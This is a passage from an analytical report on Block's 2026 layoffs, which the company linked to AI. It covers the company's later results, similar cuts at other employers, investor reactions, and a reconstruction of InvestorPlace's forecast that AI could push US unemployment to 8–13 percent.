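Square offers better evidence that the company still works well, because lending is a smaller part of its business. Its customers, shops and restaurants, quickly notice when a till stops working or nobody answers a support call. The value of the payments it handled grew 10 percent in the last quarter before the layoffs, 13 percent in each of the next two and 14 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Block attributed the faster American growth in the second quarter to gaining new customers, keeping more of its old ones and higher sales at existing shops.

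Square also had more help from salespeople, as Block has been expanding its field sales force and signing up outside firms to sell its services. Its sales and marketing costs outside Cash App rose 11 percent in the second quarter. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this spending, which Block could also have chosen with a larger staff. Cash App has gained few users. It had 59 million monthly active accounts at the end of 2025 and in June, and 60 million in September.

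Block has continued to release new products. In the second quarter it launched a $40-a-month mobile phone plan and Cash App Tags, small chips that people can attach to everyday objects and use to pay. It also added stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a fixed value in dollars. In July it released Buzz, a system in which AI agents and employees can work together on code. More than a million accounts a week were using Moneybot, an AI assistant in Cash App. Owen Jennings, the chief operating officer, expects Block to earn its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter.

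Block also reported that AI agents helped write and review "nearly all of our production code changes" in June. This is a much broader claim than any it made in February, and it suggests that AI has become a normal part of its engineers' work. But it doesn't measure how much work the agents saved, because it would count both an engineer who asks an agent to check one line and an engineer who has it write a whole program. Block doesn't compare the number of products it released before and after the layoffs either, and it had probably begun designing some of this year's products, especially the hardware, when it still had 10,000 employees.

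Some of the most likely harm from cutting too deeply would not appear in these figures. Block's second-quarter letter gives no numbers for outages, customer support wait times or the backlog of compliance checks. It also omits the current number of employees, so readers cannot tell from the letter whether Block has rehired people or replaced them with contractors.

### The layoffs of November 2026

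On Wednesday 4 November, the day after the third-quarter results, Block told some employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Business Insider obtained the message, and Baller Alert summarises its report. The cuts affected Customer Operations, Risk Operations, and Learning & Content Operations at Cash App and Square. Block declined to comment, and it is not known how many jobs were cut.

Employees in the United States were to get at least seven weeks' severance plus a week for each year of service. Those who signed a separation agreement could also receive pay for 90 days without working, bringing the total to about 20 weeks. They would get three months of health cover, half of what Block offered in February.

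The new layoffs are hard to reconcile with Dorsey's case for a single cut. eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs* quotes him as saying in February that he could either "cut gradually over months or years" or be honest and act at once. Block says the February restructuring ended in the second quarter, which would make the new layoffs a separate decision. The distinction probably matters little to employees, because this was at least the fourth round since January 2024.

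The size of the cut determines how badly this undermines Dorsey's argument. A few dozen jobs would be routine at a company of 6,000, while several hundred would mean that Block had gone back to the gradual approach he rejected. Either way, his argument had a weakness from the start, because a company that cuts staff to match what AI tools can do will have reason to cut again if the tools keep improving as quickly as he told investors they were.

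The November message is in one respect better evidence of automation than the February announcement, because it refers to the work itself. Block told staff that it was "using better tools to handle routine tasks" so that employees could concentrate on harder ones. The message did not mention AI, but answering customers' common questions is among the easiest office tasks to give a chatbot. In the spring, Block's leaders had included these jobs in the staff they needed to run the company and deliver its growth, plus a margin. By November they had changed their minds about some of these jobs, either because the tools had improved or because they had kept too many people in the spring.

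### Was the work still needed?

In November 2025, before the layoffs, Block forecast $11.98 billion of gross profit for 2026. It now expects about $650 million more, with two-fifths fewer people. The ideal comparison would be with an identical company that had the same AI tools and demand for loans but kept all 10,000 employees. Since no such company exists, the November forecast is the nearest substitute.

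That comparison favours Dorsey, but companies often forecast cautiously so they can beat the forecast later. Block also had some luck. Shaju and Srivastava note that the American economy grew in the third quarter at its fastest pace in a year, with strong consumer spending, and Block earns money when people shop and borrow. It might have beaten its forecast with 10,000 employees too, though with a larger wage bill.

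The results count against the view that the cut would quickly cripple the company. Block did not need those 4,000 people to keep its existing products selling for eight months. But many of them may have been doing work that would have mattered later, such as developing new products or strengthening checks against fraud. Block forecasts that gross profit will grow another 15 percent in 2027, to $14.52 billion. That will be a harder test of the smaller staff, because more of the growth will have to come from products that staff built.

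## Why was Block expected to set a pattern, and did others follow?

Dorsey's forecast that most companies would follow Block within a year will almost certainly prove wrong. Several large employers have since cut jobs and cited AI as a reason, but most cut between 5 and 16 percent of their staff, and some are spreading the cuts over years. Still, there was a serious argument for seeing Block as a turning point. Even if AI never did the work of 4,000 people there, other companies could feel pressure to act as though it had.

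### The argument for a turning point

Suppose a payments company cuts its staff and keeps its customers. It can spend the savings on lower fees, more advertising or new products, so its competitors have to find savings too or lose business. Investors bid up the company's shares, and boards elsewhere ask their own chief executives why they have not done the same. Executives who were already considering layoffs can now announce them more easily, because a well-known founder has said publicly that AI made such cuts possible.

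Yang had made much of this argument ten days before Block's announcement, and others took it up as soon as the shares jumped. Zeale quotes a 26 February post by the political commentator Krystal Ball, who warned that other companies "are going to want to recreate this." The next day Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026) argued that Wall Street's approval gave other chief executives permission, and perhaps an incentive, to consider doing the same. Axios added the condition that Block still had to show it could grow with far fewer people. Korinek's remark about competitive forces, made the same day, concerns the pressure from rivals.

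On 2 March, Mehdi Paryavi, who heads a data-centre think tank, took a gloomier view in Observer's *Block’s A.I. Layoffs Signal a Tipping Point for White-Collar Work* (2026). He thought AI was not yet good enough to replace experienced staff, but expected many companies to lay people off by reflex anyway. He expected large-scale replacement to come later, as the technology matured. On this view, the first wave of layoffs could spread by imitation alone and do real damage before the tools were ready.

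The pressure on competitors to follow depends on how much the first company saves. Block's expected savings of $800 million to $900 million a year are about 7 percent of this year's gross profit. A competitor would notice a disadvantage of that size but could tolerate it for some time. Block may have used the money to compete, since its sales and marketing costs rose in the second quarter by about as much as its product development costs fell, but it might have planned that spending anyway.

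The savings may also not last. Daniel Keum, who teaches management at Columbia Business School, said in May that if every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, the advantage cancels out. Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) reports his view as a warning to investors. It offers employees little comfort, because a company that doesn't cut jobs can still fall behind its competitors, even if those that do gain nothing in the end.

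### How economists replied

Claudia Sahm, chief economist at New Century Advisors, objected to treating Block as typical or its decision as inevitable. She told CNBC on 27 February that she "would not extrapolate from Block to the whole U.S. economy" and that what a company does with AI depends on its leaders. She repeated both points on 4 March in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (Sahm, 2026) and rejected Dorsey's forecast outright.

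CNBC's article, *Are Dorsey's giant job cuts the start of an AI jobs apocalypse?*, also quotes Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the accounting and consulting firm RSM, who blamed "lax judgment during a period of rapid expansion" and saw no risk to the wider labour market. Block had spent freely, including $68 million on flying its staff to a company event with Jay-Z five months before the layoffs, according to *3 questions every CEO needs to ask* (Brady, 2026). But many other technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, so Block is a poor guide to hospitals or builders and a somewhat better one to other software firms. CNBC puts technology jobs at only 5 to 7 percent of the labour force.

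Laura Ullrich, who directs North American economic research at the job site Indeed, was less reassuring. She told CNBC that companies were moving money from labour to capital spending and "investing in AI with the hope that it can replace jobs." A company acting on that hope can cut its payroll to pay for AI long before the AI does anyone's job, and several of the year's later layoffs seem to have followed this pattern.

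Sahm's claim that Dorsey had a choice conflicts most directly with the argument from competition. Suppose two companies each have 100 engineers, and new tools make every engineer 40 percent more productive. One company keeps all 100 and gets the work of 140, while the other keeps 71 and gets the same output as before for less money. If customers will pay for the additional products, the first company may win, and competition then pushes firms to adopt AI without pushing them to cut staff. If customers won't pay for more, the second company wins.

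Whether higher productivity leads to job cuts depends on the type of work. A software company usually has a long list of things it would like to build, so it can use the extra engineering capacity. A support desk that can answer twice as many calls has no use for the extra capacity unless customers call more often. The pressure to cut jobs should therefore be strongest in customer support, administration and other back-office work.

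Josh Bersin doubted the argument's first step, that cutting staff because of AI saves a company much money. His firm studied more than 70 companies in 2025 and found that most of those using AI to make individual workers more productive cut few jobs. Companies saved more only after they redesigned how the work was done. Someone also has to build, check and maintain the AI systems, and Bersin thought that for coding, running them could cost more than an engineer's salary. He advises companies on this kind of redesign and sells an AI product of his own, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Still, his point suggests that a company that copied Block's layoffs without redesigning its work would save less than it expected.

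Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, had offered a more hopeful precedent in a speech earlier that week. He said cash machines changed how banks worked without eliminating tellers. That held for several decades, although the number of tellers has fallen since customers moved to banking online.

### Did investors reward the layoffs?

Reporters gave different figures for the rise in Block's shares because they checked the price at different times. In late trading on Thursday 26 February, the shares were up more than 23 percent according to SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026), and 25 percent according to Saini and Basil of Reuters. They closed on Friday at $63.70, a gain of 16.8 percent, according to Ballesteros's *Block Inc. (XYZ) Skyrockets 16.8% as Firm Lets Go of 4K Employees* (2026). The closing price is the better measure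 because few people trade after hours, and prices then often overshoot.

Even the smaller figure doesn't measure what investors thought of the layoffs. Economists measure such reactions by comparing a company's share price with the wider market just before and after an announcement. This works when only one piece of news comes out at a time. Block announced the layoffs together with its quarterly results and a higher forecast for 2026, so the method can't separate investors' reaction to the layoffs from their reaction to the other news.

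Share prices respond to surprises, and the quarter's headline results were close to what analysts had predicted. SiliconANGLE reports adjusted earnings of 65 cents a share against an expected 64, and revenue of $6.25 billion against an expected $6.29 billion. Cash App's rapid growth may have impressed investors more, but the new profit forecast probably mattered most, and it was partly a result of the layoffs. Block predicted that adjusted operating income would rise by about $1.1 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of a year's savings from the layoffs arrived in 2026, those savings would account for roughly half of the increase. Saini and Basil quote analysts at the bank Truist, who also thought the shares were rising on hopes that a smaller staff would improve profit margins.

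The layoffs probably caused much of the jump in Block's share price, though nobody can say how much. The shares were already recovering, having risen on each of the three previous days. Axios reports that before the news they were down more than 16 percent over one year and 76 percent over five. On Friday they closed slightly below their price a year earlier.

Investors reacted less favourably to layoffs at other companies. They used to buy shares in companies that announced layoffs as part of a reorganisation and sell those whose layoffs came from falling sales. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Goldman Sachs had found this pattern had changed. Most of the recent increase in layoffs came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons such as automation, yet their shares fell by an average of 2 percent. Goldman's finding predates Block's layoffs, but it covers many companies rather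 than one.

CNBC later followed 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By 15 May, according to Market Briefs, 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price, by an average of about 25 percent. This is limited evidence that the layoffs hurt share prices, because the other ten had not fallen and the count doesn't account for other news. Salesforce, which was down 32 percent since September 2025, sells subscription software and would have suffered in February's software crash even without layoffs. By contrast, Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Layoffs 2026* summarises a Business Insider report of share gains at both Meta and Block.

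On this evidence, a chief executive who cut staff in the hope of a jump like Block's was unlikely to get one. Executives may still try, since they are more likely to remember one famous success than an average from Goldman Sachs.

### Which companies followed?

If competition pushed companies to follow Block, the effect should appear first among its direct competitors, such as PayPal, Shopify, Stripe, Adyen and Toast. None of the five appears in *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI* (Chapman, 2026), an Associated Press list from 23 October of companies whose job cuts had some connection with AI. The list is selective, so it may omit cuts at one of them, but a large cut that PayPal openly attributed to AI would have been an obvious inclusion.

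Financial technology companies as a group did cut many more jobs in 2026 than in 2025. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks job cuts announced by US-based employers, counted 15,034 in financial technology by the end of November, up 254 percent on the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Block's 4,000 cuts may make up more than a quarter of that total. Without them, the total would still be about two and a half times the previous year's, though Blumenfeld doesn't report how many of the cuts employers blamed on AI.

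Two companies that compete with Cash App for people who buy shares or bitcoin on their phones also cut jobs. Coinbase cut about 14 percent of its staff, and in June *2026 Layoffs Tracker* (Abdullahi, 2026) named Robinhood among the companies leading AI-driven job cuts.

The table below shows the larger cuts after Block's for which AI or automation was part of the explanation. Most of the details come from Chapman. Those for Procter & Gamble come from Blumenfeld, and those for Atlassian and Acrisure come from *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), a tracker last updated in October 2026. Coinbase's date is approximate, but *Companies laying off staff this year include Meta, Amazon, and Coinbase* (Koya, 2026) already listed the company on 5 May.

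| Company | Announced | Jobs | Share of staff | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlassian (software) | March | 1,600 | 10% | The "AI era" |
| Snap (social media) | April | about 1,000 | about 16% | Efficiency and reaching profit sooner |
| Meta (social media) | April | about 8,000 | about 10% | Efficiency and room for new investment |
| Coinbase (cryptocurrency) | by early May | not stated | about 14% | Partly AI, which lets small teams do more |
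| Acrisure (insurance broking) | May | about 2,250 | 11% | Faster investment in AI |
| Standard Chartered (bank) | May | not stated | over 15% of back-office staff by 2030 | Automation, data analysis and AI |
| Kroger (supermarkets) | October | 3,000 office jobs over three years | under 1% | New technology and duplicated work |
| Barclays (bank) | October | 5,000 | about 5% | A simpler organisation and AI |
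| Procter & Gamble (consumer goods) | November | not stated | 20–30% of product-supply staff by 2030 | Automation |

None of these companies removed two-fifths of its entire staff within months, as Block did. Coinbase's reasoning was the closest to Dorsey's. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that engineers using AI now finished in days what had taken a team weeks, and that Coinbase was "adjusting early and deliberately". But as a share of staff, Coinbase's cut was a third the size of Block's, and AI was only part of the reason.

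Meta's case is different and looks more like what Ullrich described. The company was cutting jobs while spending heavily on data centres and AI specialists, and expected total expenses of up to $169 billion in 2026. Layoffs can't have paid for much of that. Even if each of the 8,000 people laid off cost Meta $500,000 a year, the company would save $4 billion, or about 2 percent of the total. Building data centres also creates jobs. Goldman Sachs counts 319,000 new ones in construction (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), though these suit electricians better than laid-off programmers.

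The banks' plans fit the idea that back-office work is the most exposed. About 60 percent of Barclays' cuts will come from support functions, which the bank says include developers, and Standard Chartered is cutting only back-office jobs. Block's second round of layoffs, in November, also fell on operations staff.

It's hard to tell how many of these companies were copying Block. They could all buy the same new AI models that had impressed Dorsey over the winter, and might have reached similar decisions without him. Banks in particular have been automating back offices for decades. A board paper or an executive's account that said the company was following Block would be better evidence of imitation, but none of the public explanations in the table mentions Block.

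### How often employers blamed AI

Employers became more willing to cite AI as a reason for job cuts. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* says AI was the most common reason they gave for US cuts in March and April, when they attributed 36,831 to it. It was again the most common reason in May, according to Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026). *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from CFi.CN, gives Challenger's count of AI-attributed cuts from January to November as 142,393, up 160 percent from a year earlier. It also reports that these made up 21 percent of all announced cuts, compared with about 5 percent in the same months of 2025.

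The run of AI-attributed layoffs that began the month after Block's announcement didn't keep growing, although its timing suggests a chain reaction. By October employers attributed only about 1,200 layoffs to AI, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis described in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). The number rose to 20,992 in November. These numbers rise and fall with a few big announcements, whereas a cascade driven by competition should build from month to month as more companies feel the pressure.

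In November, for example, consumer goods makers announced 16,807 cuts, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state. Procter & Gamble's plan therefore probably accounts for a large part of the month's AI total, even though the company has until 2030 to carry it out. Even so, Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record.

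AI-attributed layoffs rose while layoffs overall fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier. Much of that drop reflects the end of 2025's mass government layoffs, but even excluding government, cuts fell by a little under a quarter. AI-attributed cuts rose by about 88,000, while all other cuts outside government fell by roughly 290,000.

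Part of the rise in layoffs attributed to AI may be relabelling. If an employer blamed restructuring for a cut in 2025 and AI for a similar one in 2026, the AI total goes up even though no more people lost their jobs. Block gave executives a reason to change the label, since Dorsey had been frank about AI and Block's shares had gone up. Angelo cites a January report by Oxford Economics, which found that many layoffs executives had linked to AI resulted from earlier over-hiring. But the figures would look much the same if AI had started to replace people while other causes of layoffs faded.

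The totals also miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. Meta planned to leave about 6,000 vacancies unfilled on top of its 8,000 layoffs, and Snap decided not to fill 300 vacancies. A company that shrinks only by not replacing people who leave may never appear in Challenger's count. This could be the more common way of reducing staff, because it requires no severance pay and attracts little attention.

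### Dorsey's one-year forecast

Taken literally, Dorsey's forecast implied that about 27 million American jobs would disappear by late February 2027. That figure assumes that employers of half the country's roughly 135 million private-sector workers would cut two-fifths of their staff. The job cuts that employers have attributed to AI so far this year equal about 0.5% of that number.

Dorsey's forecast falls far short, even though he may have meant only large or technology companies and could fairly count cuts much smaller than Block's. Duarte found 37 companies worldwide that announced AI-related layoffs between January and the start of October, some of them before Block. More than 60 percent of the affected employees worked for companies with at least 100,000 staff. Even if all 23 of CNBC's companies belonged to the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, they would make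 up less than 5 percent of it.

Surveys from before the announcement show that most companies were not yet cutting jobs because of AI. In October 2025, Goldman Sachs's investment bankers reported that 11 percent of their clients were actively doing so (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*). A survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published shortly before Block's cut, found no major effect of AI on their companies' operations. Both surveys are too old to reflect much use of the winter's new coding agents.

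A more recent poll seems to support Dorsey, but only weakly. In November 2026, 56 percent of US managers told ResumeTemplates.com that they expected their employer to cut staff in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). Only 21 percent called the cuts definite, while 35 percent called them probable. The headline question covers cuts of any size and for any reason, so a shop closing one branch would count. ResumeTemplates.com also benefits when people worry about their jobs. By contrast, Challenger's figures show employers' announced hiring plans up 36 percent on 2025.

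A large wave of announcements in the next 12 weeks could change the total, but not enough to make a majority. Dorsey may have been closer to right about what other executives think. Procter & Gamble, Standard Chartered and Kroger all expect to need fewer people for certain kinds of work, and have given themselves about three to four years to get there.

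## How did InvestorPlace arrive at 8 to 13 percent unemployment?

In the first week of March 2026, InvestorPlace's *Block's Layoffs Reveal the Dark Side of the AI Economy* forecast that AI could push US unemployment to 8 to 13 percent. The forecast applies cuts like Block's to the whole knowledge economy, a loose term for industries such as finance, software, consulting, law and media, where people mainly think for a living. The article explains little of its calculation. A calculation from official labour figures gives almost the same central estimate, 10 to 11 percent, assuming that every employer in those industries adopts AI, customers buy no more than before and hardly anyone who loses a job finds another. Milder assumptions lower the estimate to 5 or 6 percent.

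InvestorPlace publishes stock tips and investment newsletters, and the article ends with a sales pitch. It says OpenAI will probably go public during the year and offers readers a way to "position themselves" beforehand. It also argues that the companies building AI's models, chips and data centres will gain however the transition turns out, so an alarming forecast helps to sell the product. This sales motive is a good reason to check the arithmetic, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

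### The three calculations

All three calculations start from an unemployment rate of 4.2 percent and add the knowledge workers who would lose their jobs to AI.

The mildest scenario is a return to pre-pandemic staffing. Block had 3,835 employees at the end of 2019 and more than 10,000 by 2025. InvestorPlace estimated that if AI let companies across the knowledge economy return to their 2019 headcounts, unemployment would reach 5 to 8 percent, depending on how much they had over-hired and how many people found new work.

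Another calculation uses revenue per employee, which rose about 75 percent at Block when it cut staff. InvestorPlace applied similar gains to other companies, scaled to what it called realistic adoption rates, and got 8 to 16 percent. Its middle case, a 50 percent productivity gain, gave about 12 percent.

In the last scenario, financial technology companies cut their staff by 40 percent, as Block did, and the rest of the knowledge economy cuts 30 to 40 percent. Unemployment would then be between 9 and 13 percent.

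The table converts these rates into people, using a labour force of 170 million.

| Calculation | Unemployment rate | Extra unemployed people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return to pre-pandemic staffing | 5–8% | 1.4–6.5 million |
| Jump in revenue per employee | 8–16% | 6.5–20 million |
| Cut of 30–40% | 9–13% | 8–15 million |
| Combined "most likely" range | 8–13% | 6.5–15 million |
| Central case | 10–11% | 10–12 million |

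For comparison, unemployment peaked at 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

The staffing calculation's range overlaps with the combined range of 8 to 13 percent only at 8 percent. InvestorPlace calls this calculation its most conservative because most companies grew less than Block during the pandemic, but that is a reason to give it more weight in a forecast for the whole economy.

The other two calculations rest on the same fact, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Revenue per employee, like gross profit per employee, rises automatically when a company cuts staff and keeps its customers. Block's 75 percent increase comes from dividing unchanged revenue among 6,000 people instead of about 10,500, which is slightly more than the 10,205 Block actually had. It measures the size of the layoffs, not how much more each remaining employee could do.

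### Rebuilding the central estimate

In March 2026 the labour force was 170.1 million people, and 7.2 million of them were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The official categories closest to the knowledge economy are information (which includes software publishing and media), financial activities, and professional and business services. Together they had 34.3 million jobs.

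Suppose AI raises productivity in these industries by 50 percent and customers buy no more than before. A firm with 100 employees then needs only 67, so a third of the jobs disappear. More generally, if productivity rises by *g* and sales by *d*, the share of jobs lost is 1 − (1 + *d*) / (1 + *g*).

A third of 34.3 million is 11.4 million. If all of those people stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.2 to 10.9 percent. InvestorPlace expected 10 to 15 percent of displaced workers to move into AI-related jobs. If nobody else found work, the rate would be about 10 percent. Both results match the article's central case. The article doesn't give the values it used, so InvestorPlace could have reached that case with other assumptions, such as a larger knowledge economy and slower adoption.

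The next table shows how changing the assumptions affects the result. The starting case has 34.3 million workers, a 50 percent productivity gain, adoption by every employer, no growth in sales and no re-employment.

| Change to the starting case | Extra unemployed | Unemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 11.4 million | 10.9% |
| Only 20.3 million workers affected | 6.8 million | 8.2% |
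| 72.0 million workers affected | 24.0 million | 18.3% |
| Productivity gain of 25% | 6.9 million | 8.2% |
| Productivity gain of 75% | 14.7 million | 12.9% |
| Half of employers adopt AI | 5.7 million | 7.6% |
| Half of those laid off find new jobs | 5.7 million | 7.6% |
| Customers buy 25% more | 5.7 million | 7.6% |
| Customers buy 50% more | none | 4.2% |
| Half adopt, half find jobs, and sales rise 25% | 1.4 million | 5.0% |

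The definition of the knowledge economy makes the biggest difference to the unemployment rate. The figure of 20.3 million covers information, finance and insurance, and professional, scientific and technical services. It leaves out the cleaners, security guards and temporary staff whom the official statistics count under business services. The 72 million figure covers everyone in a management or professional occupation, including nurses and teachers. Moving from the narrow definition to the wide one adds ten percentage points to the unemployment rate, while raising the productivity gain from 25 to 75 percent adds less than five.

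Re-employment and sales growth are the assumptions that could eliminate the projected rise in unemployment, and their effects compound. If half of employers adopt AI, half of the people they lay off find work, and adopters sell 25 percent more, unemployment rises by less than a percentage point. None of these assumptions is extreme, but nobody knows whether all three would hold at once.

Adoption is especially hard to forecast. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) reports a 17 February speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), described three possible paths for AI. They ranged from widespread adoption that wrecks the job market to adoption that stalls completely. InvestorPlace's calculations are all closer to the first extreme.

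The simple sum also leaves out the further jobs that would be lost because laid-off workers would spend less. A full model would have to include both these losses and the new jobs.

### How many people find work again

The best official evidence on re-employment comes from a survey of people who had held a job for at least three years and lost it because their employer closed, moved, had too little work or abolished the position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) reports 3.3 million such people from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, 746,000 more than in the previous survey. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them had a job, 18.3 percent were looking for one and 15.7 percent had left the labour force.

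If the 11.4 million people in the starting case fared equally well, about 2.1 million of them would be unemployed and the national rate would be 5.5 percent. So the unemployment rate could be fairly ordinary even after a very large loss of jobs, provided other employers are still hiring.

This comparison is probably too optimistic. The 3.3 million people in the survey came from many industries and lost their jobs over three years. If AI eliminated more than three times as many jobs in a few related industries, the people who lost them would compete for the same vacancies. The survey also counts a laid-off lawyer who now drives a taxi as employed. On the other hand, some people had lost their jobs only weeks before the survey, and more of them will have found work since.

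The unemployment rate would also exclude another 1.8 million people who stopped looking for work. InvestorPlace seems to count everyone who loses a job as unemployed, which overstates the effect on the rate, though people who stop looking have still lost their livelihoods. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the official rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 only because people had left the labour force.

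### The missing timetable

InvestorPlace calls the future it predicts "imminent" but gives no dates, which makes the forecast hard to test. The timing also matters because the same number of layoffs does far more harm in one year than over ten.

Unemployed people finding jobs lowered the unemployment rate by an average of 1.09 percentage points a month in the year to February, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* (2026). That means about 1.9 million people, a quarter of the unemployed, found work each month. People losing or leaving jobs raised the rate by an average of 0.97 points a month, and people entering and leaving the labour force accounted for most of the remaining change.

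If the 11.4 million jobs disappeared evenly over ten years, or 95,000 a month, and the people who lost them found work at this usual pace, about 380,000 of them would be unemployed at any one time. That would add 0.2 points to the national unemployment rate. If the same jobs disappeared within a year, the increase would be about ten times as large, or roughly 2.2 points. Both increases would be higher in practice, since professionals often take longer than average to find a job and mass layoffs would make vacancies scarcer.

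A slower change also gives sales time to grow. InvestorPlace expects GDP to rise by 2 to 2.5 percent a year even with 10 percent structural unemployment. If the knowledge economy grew at that pace, it would produce about 25 percent more after ten years. That would reduce unemployment in the starting case from 10.9 to 7.6 percent, even if no one who was laid off found a new job. After about 18 years, growth would offset the job losses completely. The calculation therefore works best if companies get most of the productivity gain within two or three years.

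Job cuts have come far more slowly than that. US employers attributed 116,175 announced job cuts to AI in the first eight months of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026), and 142,393 by the end of November. At the eleven-month pace, the total would take about 42 years to reach 6.5 million, the bottom of InvestorPlace's range, even if nobody found another job. This count leaves out unfilled vacancies, but they would have to outnumber the announced cuts many times over to make up the difference.

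### Back to 2019 staffing

The staffing calculation is easier to check than the others because it depends on how much the knowledge economy has grown. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the three industries had 33.2 million jobs in December 2019 and 34.3 million in March 2026. Returning to the 2019 level would remove about 1.2 million jobs and raise unemployment to 4.9 percent, just below InvestorPlace's range of 5 to 8 percent. The information industry already has fewer jobs than in 2019, so it could not return to that level by cutting jobs.

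Counting by occupation gives a higher number. Management and professional occupations had 65.6 million workers in January 2020 and 72.0 million in March 2026. Reversing that growth would put another 6.4 million people out of work and raise unemployment to 7.9 percent, just below the 8 to 13 percent range. But this calculation treats every nurse, teacher and engineer added since early 2020 as surplus. Health care alone added about 2 million jobs of all kinds in that time, mostly because more patients needed treatment.

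Block itself is still more than 50 percent larger than it was in 2019. Its cut to 6,000 employees reversed about two-thirds of its growth since then.

The calculation also doesn't account for over-hiring at Block. Dorsey acknowledged the over-hiring, as Fortune (2026) reported the day after the announcement, although the InvestorPlace article stresses that he did not present the layoffs as a correction after the pandemic. If over-hiring explains part of Block's 40 percent cut, that figure is too high to apply to companies that hired more carefully, because they have less to cut.

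### Figures that do not fit together

InvestorPlace says AI would add "roughly six to nine percentage points" to unemployment, but subtracting its baseline of 4.2 percent from its range of 8 to 13 percent gives 3.8 to 8.8 points. The lower ends of these two ranges differ by 2.2 points, or about 3.7 million people.

The baseline was slightly out of date, though this hardly matters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported on 11 February that unemployment was 4.3 percent in January.

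A larger inconsistency is that the article's low and high estimates imply different numbers of knowledge workers, which shouldn't depend on how many of them lose their jobs. The article puts unemployment within the knowledge economy at 15 to 23 percent. If everyone else's rate stays at 4.2 percent, a 15 percent rate among knowledge workers produces 8 percent nationally only if they make up 35 percent of the labour force, or about 60 million people. For a 23 percent rate to produce 13 percent nationally, they must make up 47 percent, or about 80 million.

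Both problems mostly go away if the bottom of the range is about 10 percent instead of 8. If knowledge workers also start from an unemployment rate of 2.5 percent, the March figure for management and professional occupations, they make up 48 percent of the labour force at the lower end and 44 percent at the upper end. Those shares are reasonably close to the occupations' actual share of 43 percent. Perhaps InvestorPlace widened its headline range and forgot to update the other figures.

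But cutting 30 to 40 percent of the jobs in a sector of 72 million would eliminate 22 to 29 million. For national unemployment to stop at 9 to 13 percent, around half or more of the people affected would have to find other work or leave the labour force. If the sector has only 34.3 million jobs, almost nobody would have to find other work for the national rate to stay in that range, but unemployment within the sector would be over 30 percent. So it is hard to find a definition of the knowledge economy that fits both InvestorPlace's sector unemployment rates and its bleak view of re-employment.

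InvestorPlace also used one company as the model for all the others, the kind of extrapolation that Sahm rejected. Most of the employers that later cited AI cut 5 to 16 percent of their staff. If every employer in the three industries did the same, and nobody they dismissed found work, unemployment would reach 5.2 to 7.4 percent. That would be painful, but it is below InvestorPlace's range even with the most pessimistic assumption about re-employment, and most employers have announced no such cuts.

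### Would the losses be permanent?

The article's more important claim is that the job losses would be structural. InvestorPlace argues that if AI helps a company shrink a team from 50 people to 30, the company has no reason to rehire when the economy recovers, because the smaller team can already do the work.

Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, had raised a similar worry two days before Block's announcement. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) explained that when productivity is booming, higher unemployment may not mean that the economy has spare capacity. Cutting interest rates might then raise inflation without bringing back the jobs, and education or workforce programmes could work better. She also thought that job losses might come before job creation and raise unemployment for a time, but she was optimistic about the long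 run.

Cook and InvestorPlace disagree about what happens to workers whose jobs disappear. A job can disappear for good while the worker finds another. Computers permanently replaced typesetters, but most of those typesetters did not stay unemployed for the rest of their lives. For InvestorPlace's forecast to hold, new jobs must also fail to appear, or the displaced workers must be unable to do them.

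InvestorPlace gives two reasons to expect this. The first is that retraining for a skilled trade takes years of apprenticeship, and not everyone can do physical work or move house. Humanoid robots might eventually take some of those jobs too. The second and stronger reason, which Shumer had also given in February, is that AI could take new jobs as well as old ones. Earlier machines left people with an advantage in creativity, judgement and complex reasoning, so workers could move into jobs that relied on those abilities. If AI has them too, it might do the work in new occupations from the start. AI's progress since February has made this argument harder to dismiss.

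The usual reply comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who say automation has two opposite effects. Machines take over some tasks, which they call displacement, and new tasks appear that people do better, which they call reinstatement. Long-run employment depends on the balance between the two. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and three colleagues that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Among professionals, the group InvestorPlace worries about, the share was 74 percent. Cook used the same research but described the figure as 60 percent of occupations, not workers.

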